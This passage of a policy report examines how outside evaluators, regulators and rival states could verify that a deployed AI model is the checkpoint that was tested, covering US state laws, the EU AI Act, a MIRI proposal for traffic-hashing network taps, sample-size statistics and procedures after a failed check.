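An outside evaluator sees only what the lab agrees to show. California and New York require large developers to describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks, but neither state gives evaluators a right to examine the model.

Before starting, an evaluator should therefore negotiate the commitment and the supervised hash described earlier, and the right to return after the release.

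Without the return visit, the evaluator has no evidence about what the lab served to the public. Before the visit, the evaluator can collect answers from the public service through an ordinary account that the lab can't link to the evaluator. It then takes the requests and answers to the lab's premises and re-runs them on the committed weights. The lab has to supply the settings and any hidden instructions, but the weights stay on its premises.

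If the lab refuses all this, the evaluator can only test through the API, label any commitment as the lab's own and watch the public service for later changes.

### What the law requires

The three state laws' provisions on safety frameworks, transparency reports and audits don't require evidence that the released model is the tested one. The European Union has a documentation field for such evidence, but hosted services have to enter very little in it. The US government's testing framework is voluntary and unpublished.

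| Rules | Closest duty or provision | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| US framework under the June 2026 executive order | Voluntary government access before release | Published terms |
| California's SB 53 | A report on each new or substantially modified model, and a ban on misleading statements about risk | Any way to match the report to a checkpoint |
| New York's RAISE Act | The same, with fines for developers that break their own safety frameworks | The same |
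| Illinois's SB 315 | The same report, and an annual independent audit from 2028 | A duty to check the running model |
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Evidence of the model's authenticity | Anything more than a web address for a hosted service |

The federal framework comes from the White House's executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). According to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, developers may give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before releasing them to "trusted partners". The order disclaims mandatory licensing. Rozen's *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (2026) reported that the administration finalized the tests in August and that they measure hacking ability. But CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models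 remains hidden* (2026) reported that the White House had not released the framework, so outsiders can't tell whether the government asks developers for a hash. It should, because a developer may keep training a model after the government has tested it.

*California SB 53* (2025; AGORA copy) requires a developer to publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. Large developers (annual revenue above $500 million) must include summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments. They also define in their own safety frameworks how much modification counts as substantial. A large developer could quantize a model or train it a little further, decide that the change was too small to report, and leave the old assessment in place.

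The ban on misleading statements might apply to a developer that knowingly published one checkpoint's results as another's. But it exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, which would probably protect a developer that honestly thought the difference between the checkpoints was trivial. An undisclosed change of weights isn't normally a reportable incident either. Unauthorized modification of the weights counts only if it leads to death or injury.

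New York's reports are the same as California's, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* lets the attorney general seek up to $1 million from a large developer that breaks its own framework, and up to $3 million for each later violation. These penalties may be the most practical way to enforce the check under existing law. If a developer promised in its framework to compare the hash of each evaluated checkpoint with the hash of the released one, skipping the comparison would be a violation, but the law doesn't require developers to make that promise.

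New York's new AI office could perhaps also ask for a commitment to each released model in the disclosure statement that large developers must file. The Act lists only names, addresses, owners and contacts, but it lets the office decide what information the statement contains. A developer might argue that a commitment goes beyond the statement's purpose.

Illinois gives auditors the most access. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) calls the state's law the first in the US to require third-party audits of large AI developers. Wilson Sonsini confirms that the auditor can see all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted documents. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* bars the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other, and bars the developer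 from making payment depend on the result. It also requires risk summaries in a machine-readable format "to facilitate verification of model claims". The bill doesn't require these files to include a hash, though that would be an obvious thing to add.

The audit checks whether the developer complied with the law, and an auditor could probably do this without looking at a server. A more ambitious auditor could argue that it needs both hashes to decide whether the published risk assessment describes the released model. Even then, the state might not see the evidence. According to DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), the developer chooses what to redact, and no state body has an explicit right to the full report. DLA Piper also describes a draft federal bill that would license organizations to audit large developers, which would be another chance to require a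 comparison of the hashes.

In Europe, the code of practice's Model Documentation Form, described earlier, has a field for evidence of authenticity. Article 92 of the AI Act also lets the European Commission itself evaluate a general-purpose model and request access through an API or other technical means. The Commission could probably use this power to compare a released model with the tested one, but it would need a record of the tested checkpoint.

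A regulator with broader powers could require a commitment before each release, have the evaluator sign the same commitment, and send an auditor to re-run a random sample of real requests. It would still have to trust the auditor and the people who supplied the requests.

### What rival states could check

Two rival states might agree to run only models that had passed certain tests, but neither would let the other read its companies' weights or its citizens' conversations. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper by Cankaya published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in June 2026, proposes a way to check compliance anyway. It assumes that each government works with all its domestic companies and has world-class hackers.

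Its example rules include two that would connect tests with running models. Each side would give an independent body a commitment to every checkpoint, and would run only models on an approved list, which might require passing a standard set of evaluations. The check itself would work like this:

1. The two sides place network taps on the links between a group of AI servers and the outside world. The taps hash all the traffic and send out only the hashes.
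2. Both sides store the hashes. The provider also recomputes them, to make sure that the taps aren't sending anything else.
3. The provider keeps the traffic, or a way to reproduce it, and lists what it claims each part contains.
4. Later, the verifier picks some hashes at random. The provider feeds the matching data into an isolated facility inside its own data centre, with the settings needed to re-run the requests.
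5. At least three sets of computers check the data against the hashes, re-run the requests and check that the model is on the approved list. The provider trusts one set, the verifier another and a third party the last.
6. A finding leaves the facility only if the computers agree. If they find no problem, it may be just the list of hashes they checked.

Step 5 needs fast processors, which are too complex for anyone to inspect fully. Cankaya proposes that a small, simple computer give the processor the inputs but withhold the provider's claimed result. A compromised processor can't copy a result it hasn't received, so it has to do the calculation to produce a match.

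The provider worries that the verifier's equipment will be used to leak secrets through the timing of its messages or tiny variations in the light that carries them. To prevent this, the provider's own equipment converts each outgoing message from light to electricity and back, and changes its timing. The verifier gets a copy to confirm that the contents are unchanged.

Commercial attestation would be much simpler, but Cankaya doesn't expect rival states to trust it. A chip maker would have to resist both foreign governments and its own. Inspection can't prove a chip is trustworthy, because researchers have hidden a malicious change in a chip without adding any circuits, and even an electron microscope could hardly detect it. In nuclear arms control, researchers have spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple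 chips. Designing new AI chips would also take years, while taps can go on existing data centres. Both sides would still have to trust some parts of the tap system, such as the glass splitters that copy a light signal, but these contain no logic and are fairly easy to inspect.

These reasons are convincing for hostile states but much less so for a company buying a chatbot. The proposed system also needs guards, sensors and random inspections, so an ordinary customer could never use it.

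Many parts of the proposal are unfinished, and Cankaya lists the main questions:

- How much secret computing could a state do before it mattered?
- Can the provider explain all the traffic that leaves its servers, including traffic unrelated to AI requests?
- Who installs and powers the taps, and where does the verifier's end of the link sit?
- How much information may leak through faults and retries?
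- How can both sides stop signals from bypassing the taps, for instance through power lines or radio?

The taps also can't detect undeclared computers, so a state with a secret data centre could pass every check at its declared ones. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper on the taps, excludes this problem from its scope. Finding such sites is a separate task, and MIRI's *Summary* (2026) lists tracking the location of AI chips as a goal alongside certifying evaluations.

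Cankaya wants equipment that states could install within weeks or months, for less than 10% of the cost of the monitored hardware and ideally less than 1%. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) estimates that verifying rules on data centres could be possible within a few years, given serious effort. A few years seems more realistic, since nobody has yet built the whole system and tested it against attacks.

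### How many requests to check

Re-running every request would roughly double the computing needed, so most verifiers will check a sample. Suppose a provider sends a fraction f of its requests to a different model. As with randomly checked training segments, the chance that n independent choices all miss the substitution is (1 − f)ⁿ, so the chance of catching at least one substituted request is

P = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

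With f = 1% and n = 300, (0.99)³⁰⁰ is about 0.049, so the verifier has about a 95% chance of catching the provider.

| Requests checked | Chance of catching a 1% substitution | Chance of catching a 0.1% substitution |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 300 | 95% | 26% |
| 1,000 | More than 99.99% | 63% |
| 3,000 | Practically 100% | 95% |

For a 95% chance, the verifier needs about 3/f checks. This number doesn't depend on the total number of requests, so 300 checks are as informative about a billion requests as about a million, and even slow methods can be useful. Cankaya estimates that 100 GPUs could produce about 11,000 zero-knowledge proofs a day for a model with 13 billion weights, assuming one proof per request. If all of them passed, the verifier could be 95% confident that fewer than 0.028% of that day's requests broke the rules, even on a fleet of 200,000 GPUs. A model 100 times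 as large would need about ten times as many GPUs for the same assurance, if the compute needed for each proof keeps growing as slowly as it did in the original tests.

The first of the formula's three assumptions is that the records are complete. If the provider leaves the substituted requests out of its log, no sample from that log will contain one. Customers avoid this problem by keeping their own records, and the taps are meant to solve it for states. A regulator who receives the provider's log should at least compare it with records from some customers.

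The verifier must also pick records at random, and the provider must commit to its records before it learns which ones were picked. Even then, a random sample of all traffic gives little protection to a small group. If a provider cheats one customer who sends one in every 10,000 requests, 300 checks have only about a 3% chance of including any of that customer's requests. The verifier should sample separately from any group it particularly wants to protect.

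Finally, the formula assumes that the test detects every substitution it checks. If it detects only half, f becomes f/2, and 300 checks catch a 1% substitution 78% of the time instead of 95%. Short answers are a particular problem for statistical re-runs, which may need hundreds of tokens to detect a quantized model.

### When a check fails

A test can also flag requests that the provider served honestly. If it wrongly flags 1% of them, an honest provider has a 95% chance of at least one alarm in 300 checks. A perfect test would have the same chance of catching a provider that cheats on 1% of requests, so the verifier would learn almost nothing from a single alarm.

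Counting alarms is of limited help. With that test, 300 checks would produce about three alarms for the honest provider and six for the cheating one. To keep the risk of a false accusation below 5%, the verifier would have to wait for seven alarms, and would then catch the cheating provider only about 39% of the time. The verifier can do better by using the statistical test as a first filter and repeating each flagged request exactly, under the recorded conditions. To keep the risk of any false alarm in 300 checks below 1%, the two steps together must wrongly flag no more than about one honest request in 30,000.

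Cankaya distinguishes three kinds of failure. If the provider can't produce data that match a hash, it has failed the check outright, since otherwise a provider could cheat by deleting the evidence. If the data match but the re-run gives a different result, the provider may have run another model, recorded the wrong settings or had a technical fault. If the computers in the isolated facility produce different results from one another, nothing leaves the facility and the discrepancy needs investigating.

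A mismatch alone doesn't show whether the provider cheated or the system malfunctioned. The checks won't deter cheating if the provider can always blame a malfunction, but the arrangement will soon collapse if the verifier treats every bug as cheating. Cankaya recommends testing the system beforehand to learn which false alarms are typical, and agreeing in advance on steps that reveal progressively more information until the two sides can identify the cause.

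For an AI service, the verifier could first repeat the re-run and check the recorded settings. It could then examine more requests from the same server and hour, because a faulty machine will often affect those too, in a recognisable way. If the cause is still unclear, an independent expert could inspect the server and its logs. Each step needs a deadline, and the provider has to keep the relevant records until the case is closed.

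Someone also has to make the final decision. A customer can decide for itself whether to leave, but needs a contract that names an arbitrator to get its money back. An evaluator can publish the mismatch along with the lab's explanation. In New York, the attorney general can sue, and a court would weigh the evidence. Rival states have no such court, and Cankaya leaves the political side of an investigation out of the design. The states would have to agree on a procedure while drafting the treaty, because neither is likely to accept the other's choice of judge after an accusation.
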